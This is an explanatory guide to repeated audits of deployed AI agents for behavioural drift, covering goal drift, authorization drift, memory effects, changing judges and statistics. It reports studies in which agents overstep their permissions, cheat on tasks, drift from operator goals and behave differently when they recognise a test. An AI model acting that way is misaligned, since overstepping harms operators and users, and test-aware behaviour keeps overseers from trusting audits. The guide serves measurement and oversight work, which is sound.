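The comparison of 23 models used a single session of 1,242 user turns. The gap was at least 0.30, a tenth of the scale, for 17 of them. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points in the session, the gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap, and Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. In a September 2026 extension, the gap reached 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and stayed near zero for GPT-6.

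These comparisons between models rest on one representative session, with two others as a check. Claude had produced the representative session, so other companies' models were continuing a conversation they hadn't written. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the average gap was only 0.165, and five judge models disagreed about its direction.

The evidence for how the gap changes over time is stronger than the evidence for its size. The gap was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through a session, and shrank slightly afterwards. Summarising the conversation made almost no difference (an average change of −0.03 over 169 summaries). Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect to the agent's own history. These results suggest that models respond to being in the middle of real work, and that the change does not build up gradually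 over thousands of steps.

After a long session, several Anthropic models added explanations or formatting even though they had been asked for only one command. This could break software that expects the command alone.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal its operator set. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. In one test, agents had to pursue profit first and then switch to their main goal of cutting carbon emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they tended to stick with profitable, polluting companies. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly kept to its goal even after 64.

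To find the cause, Arike and colleagues cleared the conversation at the switch but kept the instructions and investments. Drift then no longer increased with the length of the first phase. In another test, they replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. The agents seem to have been copying the pattern of their own earlier trades.

Those models are old, and newer ones resist the original pressures much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 30 steps of messages urging them to abandon their goal, and found almost no drift. But several drifted when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests. An operator who switches to a better model but keeps the old conversation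 may therefore keep some of the old behaviour.

Menon and colleagues also rewrote the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A correction to the system prompt might work in new conversations but fail in those already under way. The study used only ten runs per test in the investment firm and five in a simulated emergency room, and its results varied between the two settings.

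Documents that an agent reads can put the same kind of pressure on it. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) instructed coding agents to favour speed over a repeated security check, then placed comments in the code that argued for the check. By the ninth of 12 tasks, GPT-5 mini was ignoring the instruction in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely did so in this test.

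GPT-5 mini disobeyed, but its behaviour was arguably safer. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that testers have no agreed criterion for goal drift and struggle to distinguish it from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives. An audit standard therefore has to state in advance which changes in behaviour the operator would accept.

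### Authorization drift and the Agent Stability Index

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" differently, to mean that an agent exceeds its permission within a single task, which can happen without anything changing between two dates. For example, an agent might search a manager's mailbox when a user has only asked it to draft an email.

Cao and colleagues built a benchmark of 648 tasks, each with a tempting shortcut that the agent isn't allowed to take. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% of its runs but overstepped in 57.1%. Across the 13 models, the more capable ones generally overstepped more. At least one run stayed within bounds and completed the task on 86% of the tasks analysed, so most of those tasks didn't require overstepping. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke overreach and describe the benchmark as a stress test, so the 57.1%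 is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work. An auditor could still run the benchmark in two waves and count a change in the rate as drift in the usual sense.

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index, a single number for how closely a system of several agents still behaves as it did in its first 20 interactions:

ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B

C stands for response consistency, T for tool use, I for coordination between agents, and B for behavioural boundaries, which include how often humans have to step in. Each is the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable. Rath calculates the index over 50 interactions at a time and counts it as drift if it is below 0.75 three times in a row.

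All of Rath's results come from simulation. The study reports that drift cut task success from 87.3% to 50.6% across 847 simulated workflows, but an operator can't tell from this how fast a real agent will change. The index can also stay high despite a serious failure. Calibration is one of the three measures in C and makes up a tenth of the index. If it fell from 1 to 0 while every other measure stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.90, well above the alarm level.

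### Can an audit change the agent?

An agent with memory may store the tests it is given. Suppose an auditor sends the shop's agent 100 false claims about broken kettles to see whether it can be tricked. The agent rejects them and records in its memory that people who report broken kettles are usually lying. It might then turn away real customers, and its score would fall in the next wave because of the audit itself. The audit could also raise the agent's score if it had stored the right answers to January's probes. It is unclear how often either happens in deployed agents.

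The research described above mostly avoids the problem. Ding and colleagues questioned copies that they then discarded, and Wang and colleagues froze the agents' memory during tests. An outside auditor needs the operator's help to do either. An auditor who can only talk to the live agent should at least tell the operator when the tests took place, so that the operator can find the records the tests left. Deleting those records may not be enough if the agent has already drawn lessons from them.

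### Comparing a fresh copy with the agent in use

Because accumulated text can change behaviour on its own, each wave should test both a fresh copy and a copy of the agent as it stands. The fresh copy has the current model, instructions, documents and tools, but no stored memory or past conversation. Both copies get the same probes, under the same fixed conditions. In the shop's case the results might look like this:

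| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy | 90% | 89% | −1 |
| Agent in use | 90% | 82% | −8 |
| Gap between them | 0 | −7 | −7 |

The agent in use has lost eight points, while the fresh copy has lost one, which could easily be chance. The other seven points are lost only when the agent has its accumulated memory, so the operator should check that memory first. If both copies had fallen to 82%, the more likely causes would be the model, its serving system, the instructions, the documents or the tools.

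The fresh copy might also do worse than the agent in use, because good notes can make up for a weaker model. When Bensal and colleagues stored correct beliefs in the notes, models correctly answered 72–87% of the moral questions they had got wrong without notes. An operator who cleared such notes would lose that benefit.

If the model changed between waves, the gap may reflect how the new model uses the old notes. Running the new model with a saved copy of January's memory helps show whether the notes changed or the model's response to them did.

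The judge should not see the agent's memory when scoring whether the agent agreed with a user. In *PersistBench* (2026), switching off memory made five models much less sycophantic, but they still failed about 30% of the time on average. The judge saw the stored beliefs whether memory was on or off, so it may have marked some replies as agreeing with beliefs the model never received.

Many agents keep separate notes on each customer, so they have thousands of accumulated states. An auditor has to test a sample of these states, including some with the longest histories, because testing a copy with one customer's notes reveals little about how the agent treats other customers.

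## How should a repeated audit be designed?

To run a repeated audit, an auditor chooses the properties to measure, writes probes for them, fixes the test conditions, runs a baseline, reruns the audit later, scores the replies and reports the result. Mistakes made before the baseline are the hardest to repair, because the provider may have retired the baseline model by the time of the rerun, and the auditor cannot recover settings or replies that were not saved.

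### Choosing the properties

An audit should measure a property if a change in it would do harm. Wrong refund decisions cost the online shop money, and an agent that accepts false claims about the policy makes promises the shop must either honour or break. The properties should also be able to change separately. If the scores on two test batteries always rise and fall together, running both adds work but little information.

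The auditor also needs right answers that are hard to dispute. Kaplan checked whether any reasonable person would disagree with the preferred answer to each question. When that answer depended on who was in charge, the scenario itself had to establish who that was, and a user's claim to be the manager wasn't enough.

The five properties differ in how much judgement the auditor needs to score them. Accuracy is scored against an answer key, and calibration is scored using the same key and the agent's stated confidence. Anchoring needs only arithmetic, and the auditor doesn't have to know the true figure. For false-premise resistance, the auditor knows that the premise is false but still has to decide whether a vague reply such as "postage refunds depend on the item" corrects it. Scoring tone is entirely a matter of judgement.

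Any fixed list of properties can miss a change that nobody thought to measure. Red Hat's 2026 guide to testing agents opens with an agent that, after an update, runs a web search whenever a user says hello. None of the five properties is sure to reveal that. A simple precaution is to also count things that need no judge, such as tool calls, reply lengths and unfinished replies. After Kaplan retrained a reasoning model on medical advice, the model ran out of space before answering at least once on 30% to 40% of probes, which had almost never happened before. An auditor could tell from this count that the model had changed, but not how it had changed.

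A broad pilot also helps. Kaplan's pilot covered seven dimensions of behaviour, and two of them shifted clearly while the overall score did not move. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two, because a property chosen for its large change in a pilot tends to show a smaller change the next time. The drop in one of the two shrank from about 18 points to 12.

### Writing the probes

The auditor should write down the expected behaviour before the agent answers. Red Hat keeps each test question in a file with the tools the agent should call and the words its reply should contain. A question about returning electronics should make the agent consult the knowledge base, while "Hello" should trigger no tools. Software can check the tool calls and the reply's wording without a judge.

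Red Hat sends each question eight times by default and passes the agent if it succeeds on a set share of attempts, such as 85%. This works for blocking a bad release but is too coarse for measuring drift, because an agent that drops from eight successes to seven still passes. An auditor looking for drift should therefore record the number of successes for each question.

Kaplan used six wordings of each question so that no result depended on a single phrase. The six count as one question for statistical purposes. Any dates in the questions should be relative, because "I bought this kettle on 5 January" describes a valid return in January but an expired one in June, whereas "I bought this kettle nine days ago" describes a valid return in both waves.

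### Old probes or new ones?

If an auditor reuses the same probes in each audit, a change in the score can't come from a change in the probes. But the probes may have leaked into a newer model's training data. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin compare this to teaching to the test, and recommend varying the probes or generating new ones. Private probes are less likely to leak than public ones, but an auditor testing a hosted model still has to send every probe to the provider.

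Results in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) hint that exposure to test material can grow from one model version to the next. Zhang and Yang tested whether models recognised research proposals based on conference submissions, and checked the titles the models gave. Qwen 3.5 recognised 12% of the proposals, and Qwen 3.6 recognised 29%. This doesn't prove that the proposals were in the training data, because a model can sometimes work out a title from the content.

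New probes avoid the leak but may be harder than the old ones. A sensible compromise is to keep a shared core and replace the rest in each wave. Suppose the shop's auditor keeps 120 of the 200 probes and replaces 80. The agent scores 90% on the core both times but falls from 90% to 80% on the rotating part. Either the new probes are harder, or the agent has got worse and a leak has kept its core score high.

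The auditor can check whether the new questions are harder by giving both rotating sets to a reference model whose weights never change, such as a downloaded one. If that model also scores ten points lower on the June set, the new questions are probably harder. If it scores the same on both, the auditor should suspect a problem with the core set.

The rotating part can also reveal failures that the core can't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same new model. In one test, Anthropic screened training sessions for misuse of passwords and other credentials. On a fixed set of older tasks, it flagged fewer than 0.01% of sessions for every model, and none for Mythos 5.1. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training tasks, including newer ones, it flagged 0.43%. The difference may reflect the tasks more than the model, but an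 audit limited to the older tasks would have flagged nothing for Mythos 5.1.

### Fixing and logging the conditions

The auditor should hold these conditions constant where possible and record them every time:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact text of every prompt, including the system prompt | Rewording can look like drift |
| The identifier requested and the model name returned | An alias may point to a new snapshot |
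| The route, such as the API or the chat window | The same model can behave differently through each |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | A provider may change its defaults |
| Tools, documents and memory | A changed tool can make the agent seem to have changed |
| Date and time of each call | The auditor can match a dip to a known fault |
| Failed and unfinished calls | Leaving them out can hide a decline |

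The returned name can expose a redirected alias, but not version drift.

Failed calls can change a result considerably. Suppose the shop's agent gets 164 of the 200 June probes right and 16 wrong, and times out on the other 20. It scores 91% if the auditor leaves out the timeouts, slightly better than January's 90%, but 82% if the auditor counts them as wrong. Either rule can be defensible, but the auditor has to use the same one in both waves and should report the number of failed calls.

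Repeating a failed call until it works can also bias the result. Kaplan's main experiments did this when a model ran out of space before answering. A later experiment suggested that these retries had hidden some of the drift, because the longest stretches of reasoning seemed to contain more of it.

### Running the baseline and the rerun

The auditor should run the baseline twice soon after the agent goes live, to include a null test. The later rerun uses the same script on a fresh copy of the agent and a copy of the one in use. Red Hat runs its quick automatic checks every night, but a full audit with a judge costs more and will usually run less often.

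Auditors cannot hold every test condition constant. Kaplan ran one unchanged model on different rented servers and found that its scores varied by up to about three points. Auditors can check for such effects by testing an unchanged model as a control in every session. If the control's score shifts along with the agent's, the cause may be the audit rather than the agent.

Sometimes the audit has to change, for example because its length limit cuts off a newer model's replies. The auditor should then run the old and new versions of the audit side by side for one wave, so that later results can still be linked to earlier ones.

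### Scoring when the judge changes

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that small choices, such as the prompt wording or the model used, shifted automated labelling results by 12 to 85 percentage points. The auditor therefore has to fix and log the judge's model, prompt and settings as well as the agent's.

Even then, the judge may drift. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed models, a Gemini judge changed its labels on answers it had scored a day earlier, although the researchers had altered nothing. A Claude judge rescored the same 150 answers and matched its own earlier labels on 95.3% of them. The likely cause was the program that connected the researchers to Gemini, which had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens of its own text before each prompt. The researchers switched off automatic updates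 and rescored the affected comparisons.

Replacing the judge with a newer model can have a larger effect, and the direction is hard to predict. Zhang and Yang had older and newer models score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a small set and 0.73 on a larger one, while Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote specific comments on each. A newer judge also does not reliably score better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust gain from one MiniMax release to the next.

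The remedy is to keep every reply and have one judge score both waves together. Suppose a model judges whether the shop agent's replies are courteous, and its provider updates it in April:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| January replies | 80% | 71% |
| June replies | not scored | 70% |

The agent's courtesy score fell from 80% in January to 70% in June, but nine of those ten points come from the change of judge, because the new judge gives January's replies only 71%. If the old judge is still available, the auditor can have it score June's replies as a check. Shuffling the replies and hiding their dates also helps, particularly when the judge is a person.

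Rescoring is usually cheap. Rescoring 200 short replies would cost about 31 cents at the prices Li gives for a strong judge, though long agent sessions cost more.

The auditor can skip the rescoring and add nine points to every score from the new judge only if the new judge is stricter than the old one by the same amount on every item. Gemma 4, for example, scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher, so no single correction would fit both. Zhang and Yang suggest first testing a new judge on a fixed set of items, which takes about 200 calls. If the new judge gives most items the same score, it is unusable. If it ranks them differently from the old judge, rescoring is needed. A simple adjustment is enough only when the scores have shifted without changing the ranking.

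Rescoring can't reveal changes that the new judge can't detect. If courtesy fell in such a way, both waves would still get the same score.

### Reporting the result

The report should give a separate result for each property, with its uncertainty. It should also list the failed calls, every difference in conditions between waves, and the probes the auditor added or dropped. If the audit finds no change, the report should state how large a change the audit could have missed. The auditor can publish retired probes as examples but should keep the core probes private. The auditor should also pass the stored replies to whoever runs the next wave.

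### Tools for rerunning an audit

Some developers now run nearly the same audit on each new model. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, released in October 2025, automates most of this work. A person writes a short scenario, and an "auditor" model turns it into a conversation with the model under test, playing the users and simulating the tools. A judge model then scores the transcript.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. Anthropic ran each model through every scenario with two auditor models, and three judges scored each conversation, which produced 1,086 sets of scores per model. Running older and newer models on the same scenarios made their scores comparable.

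Petri's auditor model improvises, so the conversation varies between runs. A new auditor model may press harder or write more convincing customers, so its version also needs to stay fixed. Petri 3.0 made this easier by separating the auditor from the model under test. In May, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Meridian, a nonprofit, had taken over development from Anthropic. Anthropic hopes the move will make Petri's results more credible as neutral evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute already uses the tool to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

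Anthropic uses a larger automated audit in its system cards. For the September 2026 card on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions per model from about 2,100 scenarios. The judge scores every transcript on several dozen qualities, even those that hardly apply to it, so the scores depend heavily on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

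That mix also changes. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the company's April 2026 card, reports about 1,150 scenarios at that time. A reader who wants to know whether Claude has improved should therefore compare the scores of old and new models within the same card, not across cards. Compared this way, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5.

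These audits cover the provider's model before release, so the shop still has to test its own agent. The shop could adapt Petri, whose Dish add-on runs tests with a deployed system's real prompt and surrounding software, or write a simpler script like Red Hat's.

### Agents that recognise a test

An audit is misleading if the agent behaves differently when tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asking which were which. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

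The study used direct questions, so it shows what the models can recognise but not whether recognising a test changes their behaviour. A constant effect on behaviour would matter little when comparing waves, but a newer model could appear to have improved only because it recognises more tests or changes its behaviour more when it does.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how large this error could be. The task had an easy way to cheat. In some runs, the first line of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

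| Share of runs with cheating | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

An audit disclosed to the agent would have found twice as much improvement as an undisclosed one. The work took only a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

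Evaluation awareness has already interrupted some repeated tests. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of a test suite it had used on earlier models. Haiku had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how the model behaves in real situations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model for the same reason.

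The evidence on how much test recognition changes behaviour is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated with misuse modestly more often, according to the system card passage in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 openly recognised tests much more than before, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour. Kaplan's most test-like probes showed no more or less drift than the others, but the models were small and nearly all the probes looked artificial.

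*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites more recent evidence, from the Mythos 5.2 system card, that is harder to dismiss. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, readings of its internal state linked its recognition that it was being tested to a choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little idea of how much those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done, so nobody can correct the audit scores for the effect.

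Making an audit's tests more realistic can change what they measure. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a filter that rejects implausible messages from the auditor. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested by a median of 47%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic thought the models probably missed opportunities for such actions because the rewritten scenarios hid them among ordinary material. Comparing an old model on the original scenarios with a new one on the rewritten scenarios would have made the new model look more restrained than it was.

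Realism doesn't always have this side effect. In another 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave the auditor model real system prompts, tools and code. The audits' realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in how often the tested models cheated.

The shop's auditor can base probes on real customer messages, with personal details removed, and send them through the same system that customers use. It's also worth running a few probes twice in each wave, once with a line announcing a test and once without. If the gap between the two sets of results grows from January to June, the agent has become more sensitive to being tested, and an apparent improvement may not extend to how it treats customers.

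## How can an auditor tell a real change from noise?

An unchanged agent rarely gets the same score twice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two causes. The agent may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and a different set of equally fair questions may happen to be easier. If an auditor only wants to know whether the agent now handles a particular set of 200 refund requests differently, they have to allow for variation in the answers. To describe how the agent treats customers in general, they also have to allow for variation in the questions.

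In an October 2026 study of drift, Kaplan deals with both and also states how large a change the study could have missed. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which can't. Both are small, downloadable models. To create drift of known strength, Kaplan retrained copies of each on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all.

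Each copy then answered three batteries of questions. The self-interest battery measures whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't need. The oversight battery measures whether it lets people stop or modify it. Both have 30 question families, each with six wordings. The harmful-requests battery has 35 single questions, which the model should refuse. Kaplan defines drift as the change in the share of acceptable answers compared with a copy that learned only correct advice. This comparison removes the effect of retraining itself, which can weaken refusals even when all the advice is correct.

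### The null test

Before comparing audits from two dates, an auditor should run the same version of the agent twice and compare the results. Kaplan had every version of both models answer every probe twice. On the self-interest battery, the two samples typically differed by about three points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fits the data, excluded zero in two of 40 such comparisons, which is the number a 5% error rate predicts. On the other two batteries, it excluded zero in one of 40 and none of 40.

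*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) explains why the true difference in a null test is exactly zero. The two samples are interchangeable, so this holds however biased the judge is. Individual answers vary more than totals do. In that study, an unmodified model got the same result twice on only 31 of 40 hard maths and programming problems. A list of answers that changed between audits is therefore weak evidence of drift until the auditor knows how many change when the model stays the same.

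Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against turning down the model's randomness setting to remove noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and may not help. Suppose the agent's chance of answering a true/false question correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the battery. With the randomness off, the agent always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. The total noise from one answer per question stays the same, but repeating the questions can no longer average any of it away.

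A null test completed in one afternoon misses differences between sessions, such as the variation Kaplan found between servers, so the two baseline samples should come from different days. Facchini's venture-screening audit repeated one measurement after five weeks.

### Comparing answers probe by probe

The online shop's agent got 180 of 200 refund requests right in January (90%) and 164 of 200 in June (82%). The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into a measurement, is 3.4 points for the difference between those two percentages. The eight-point fall therefore has a 95% interval of 8 ± 6.8, or about 1 to 15 points.

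A paired comparison looks at each probe in both waves. Suppose 24 answers went from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, while the other 168 stayed the same. With b = 24, c = 8 and n = 200, the standard error is

SE = √{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n} = 2.8 points

and the interval narrows to about 3 to 13 points. There is also a simple check that needs no standard error. If nothing had changed, a flip in either direction would be equally likely, and 32 coin tosses split 24 to 8 or more unevenly only about seven times in a thousand.

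Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard in both waves, so much of the variation between questions cancels. If the agent's results on a probe in January told the auditor nothing about June, pairing would gain nothing. Wang calculates the gain for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when two typical models each solve about half:

| Method | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level |
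|---|---|
| Compare total scores, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Compare total scores, averaging many answers per question | 8 points |
| Compare question by question, one answer each | 8 points |
| Compare question by question, averaging many answers | 2–4 points |

Averaging helps so much here because, in the tests Wang examined, randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does.

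### Six wordings are not six questions

An agent that misunderstands a question in one wording will often misunderstand it in the other five. The six replies therefore partly repeat the same evidence, and a formula that treats them as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. Miller found this effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Treating every question as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while grouping the questions by passage gave 1.34.

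In Kaplan's data, the overlap between wordings as much as tripled the variance of a comparison, so in the worst case 180 replies contained only as much information as 60 independent ones. Kaplan therefore calculates intervals by resampling whole question families. A program draws 30 families at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculates the drift. It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty.

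This could overturn the shop's result. If its 200 probes were 40 situations in five wordings each, and the variance tripled, the standard error would rise from 2.8 points to 4.8. An eight-point fall could then easily be chance. Results can also cluster when probes depend on the same rule. One faulty note about opened goods might spoil 16 answers at once, and those errors would be strong evidence about that rule but weak evidence about the rest of the policy.

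### The smallest change an audit can detect

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that an audit would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. Kaplan puts it at 2.8 standard errors for an 80% probability and a test with a 5% false alarm rate. A measured change has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. A true change of exactly that size would be missed half the time, because the measurement is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. A true change 0.84 standard errors larger would be detected 80% of the time.

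For the shop's paired comparison, this gives a detectable change of 2.8 × 2.8 = 7.8 points. The audit would miss a true fall of five points more than half the time. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving the detectable change to 3.9 points takes four times as many questions, or 800. If the auditor wants to catch a change 90% of the time, the detectable change is 1.16 times as large.

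With 30 question families, Kaplan could detect changes of roughly 3 to 11 percentage points on self-interest and oversight. The smallest detectable changes were for Qwen with reasoning on, which varied little because it gave an acceptable self-interest answer about 95% of the time. On harmful requests, with only 35 questions, the detectable change was 11 to 23 points. If an agent's rate of complying with harmful requests rose by 10 points, this battery would probably not detect the change.

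Miller gives the number of questions an auditor needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the change to detect, and ω² is how much the true change varies from question to question. For waves A and B, σ² is the randomness of the answers and K is the number of answers per question. In Miller's example, 198 questions asked once can detect a change of 13.2 points. Asking each question ten times reduces this to 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, 792 questions asked once could detect a change of 6.6 points with fewer than half as many replies. Repeats are still useful when good questions are scarce.

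Rare failures need far larger audits. Suppose a study reports that a model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. The number of replies needed from each version to detect such a change is

n = 2.8² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991) / 0.005² ≈ 4,000

and that assumes all the replies are independent. With overlapping questions it could be three times as many. Kaplan notes that the evaluation Betley and colleagues used in their work on misaligned models has only eight questions, so no number of repeated answers gives it more than eight independent units. An auditor who is worried about a rare failure should write probes that provoke it more often, so that a change in its rate is large enough to see.

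A more consistent judge would have reduced the noise in Kaplan's comparisons very little. When the same judge scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them, and its inconsistency made up only 2% to 16% of the noise in a comparison. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness. However, rescoring doesn't reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time. Kaplan's judge had trouble with replies that misread the question, and when those were excluded, three borderline results disappeared but the main ones remained.

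### What a result of "no change" rules out

A small audit can fail to find almost anything, so "no significant change" means little without a limit on what the audit could have missed. Kaplan states that limit as an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. (The interval is 90% because the auditor makes two separate claims, each tested at the 5% level: that the score hasn't fallen by more than the bound, and that it hasn't risen by more.)

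None of these three changes in self-interest was statistically significant:

| Comparison | Measured change | 90% interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful advice against 0% | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful advice against 0% | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | ±9.2 |
| Llama: correct advice only against the original model | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | ±8.6 |

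Only the result for 75% harmful advice is good evidence that the answers changed little. The 25% result probably reflects real drift, since larger shares of harmful advice moved the same model much further in the same direction.

Very large audits have the opposite problem, because an effect far too small to matter still looks significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can report on their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, so it instead reports the tightest bound on the effect that its data support. Readers can then decide whether that bound is tight enough.

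An operator who has to decide whether to keep an agent should set the limit beforehand, because it will be tempting later to pick one that the agent meets. Kaplan did this in the earlier study, choosing 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale. The study used 220 prompts, which gave an overall interval of about ±0.11 points. An interval of ±0.2 would have taken 70 prompts, and ±0.05 about 1,100.

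### Drift that reasoning hid

Kaplan used known doses of harmful advice to check that the method detects drift. The table shows the percentage-point change in acceptable self-interest answers compared with the copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
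| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75%, the change with reasoning on was about one point, too small to detect. With reasoning off, the same weights produced a 30-point fall. On medical questions it hadn't seen in training, the 75% copy also gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

Kaplan also measured the model's internal activity along a direction associated with power-seeking. At 75%, this measure had moved 71% of the way to its value in the fully harmful copy, so the training had changed the model even though its reasoned answers looked normal. Such measures can't replace the behavioural test, because training on correct advice alone moved this one about twice as far as adding harmful content then did.

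A small amount of reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment, the 75% copy fell 21 points with no reasoning and five points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, a limit that usually cut the model off before it had finished. An operator who shortens an agent's reasoning to save money might see no change for a while and then a sudden one.

Kaplan considers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may let the model's original safety training take effect again. Reasoning also pushes every version of the model towards 100%, which may leave too little room on the scale for differences to show.

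A ceiling effect can't explain much of the gap. With reasoning off, the share of acceptable answers fell from 87.8% to 57.4%, which cuts the odds by a factor of about five. The same cut in odds would lower the correct-advice copy's score from 96.6% with reasoning on to 84% with it off. This 12-point fall would be four times the smallest the battery could detect.

Kaplan replaced the reasoning with filler, either a row of dots or one repeated sentence, to separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of having a reasoning phase at all. At 75% harmful, the fall was 23 points with nothing before the answer, 15 with filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. This suggests that the content matters. Having a reasoning phase may also help a little, but the evidence for this is weak, since only one of four comparisons between filler and nothing was significant. Retraining the model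 on examples that include reasoning would be a more direct test.

Less than 2% of replies had unacceptable reasoning followed by an acceptable answer, so the model doesn't seem to have been covering up unacceptable reasoning with polite answers. Kaplan still can't rule out that a model might hide drift on purpose when it recognises a test.

Noise can't explain the contrast between one point and 30, but some of the details are less certain. With reasoning on, Kaplan tested most doses on different servers from the 0% copy, and the ±2.9 bound leaves out variation between servers. A second copy trained at 75% with a different random seed gave a bound of ±4.3. Most other doses had only one training run, and Kaplan calculated the bounds after seeing the data. Both models are small, and the drift came from deliberate retraining, so the study doesn't show whether a provider's update to a large model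 would behave the same way.

### Sixty tests a year

An auditor who measures five properties in twelve monthly waves and compares each result with the baseline runs 60 tests. At the 5% significance level, an agent that never changes will produce 60 × 0.05 = 3 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

The comparisons aren't fully independent, because every wave shares the same baseline. If the agent scored high by chance in January, it will seem worse in every month that follows. The expected number of false alarms is still three, but they tend to come in clusters. Averaging two baseline runs reduces the problem. In Kaplan's earlier study, it cut the correlation between comparisons from 0.49 to 0.12.

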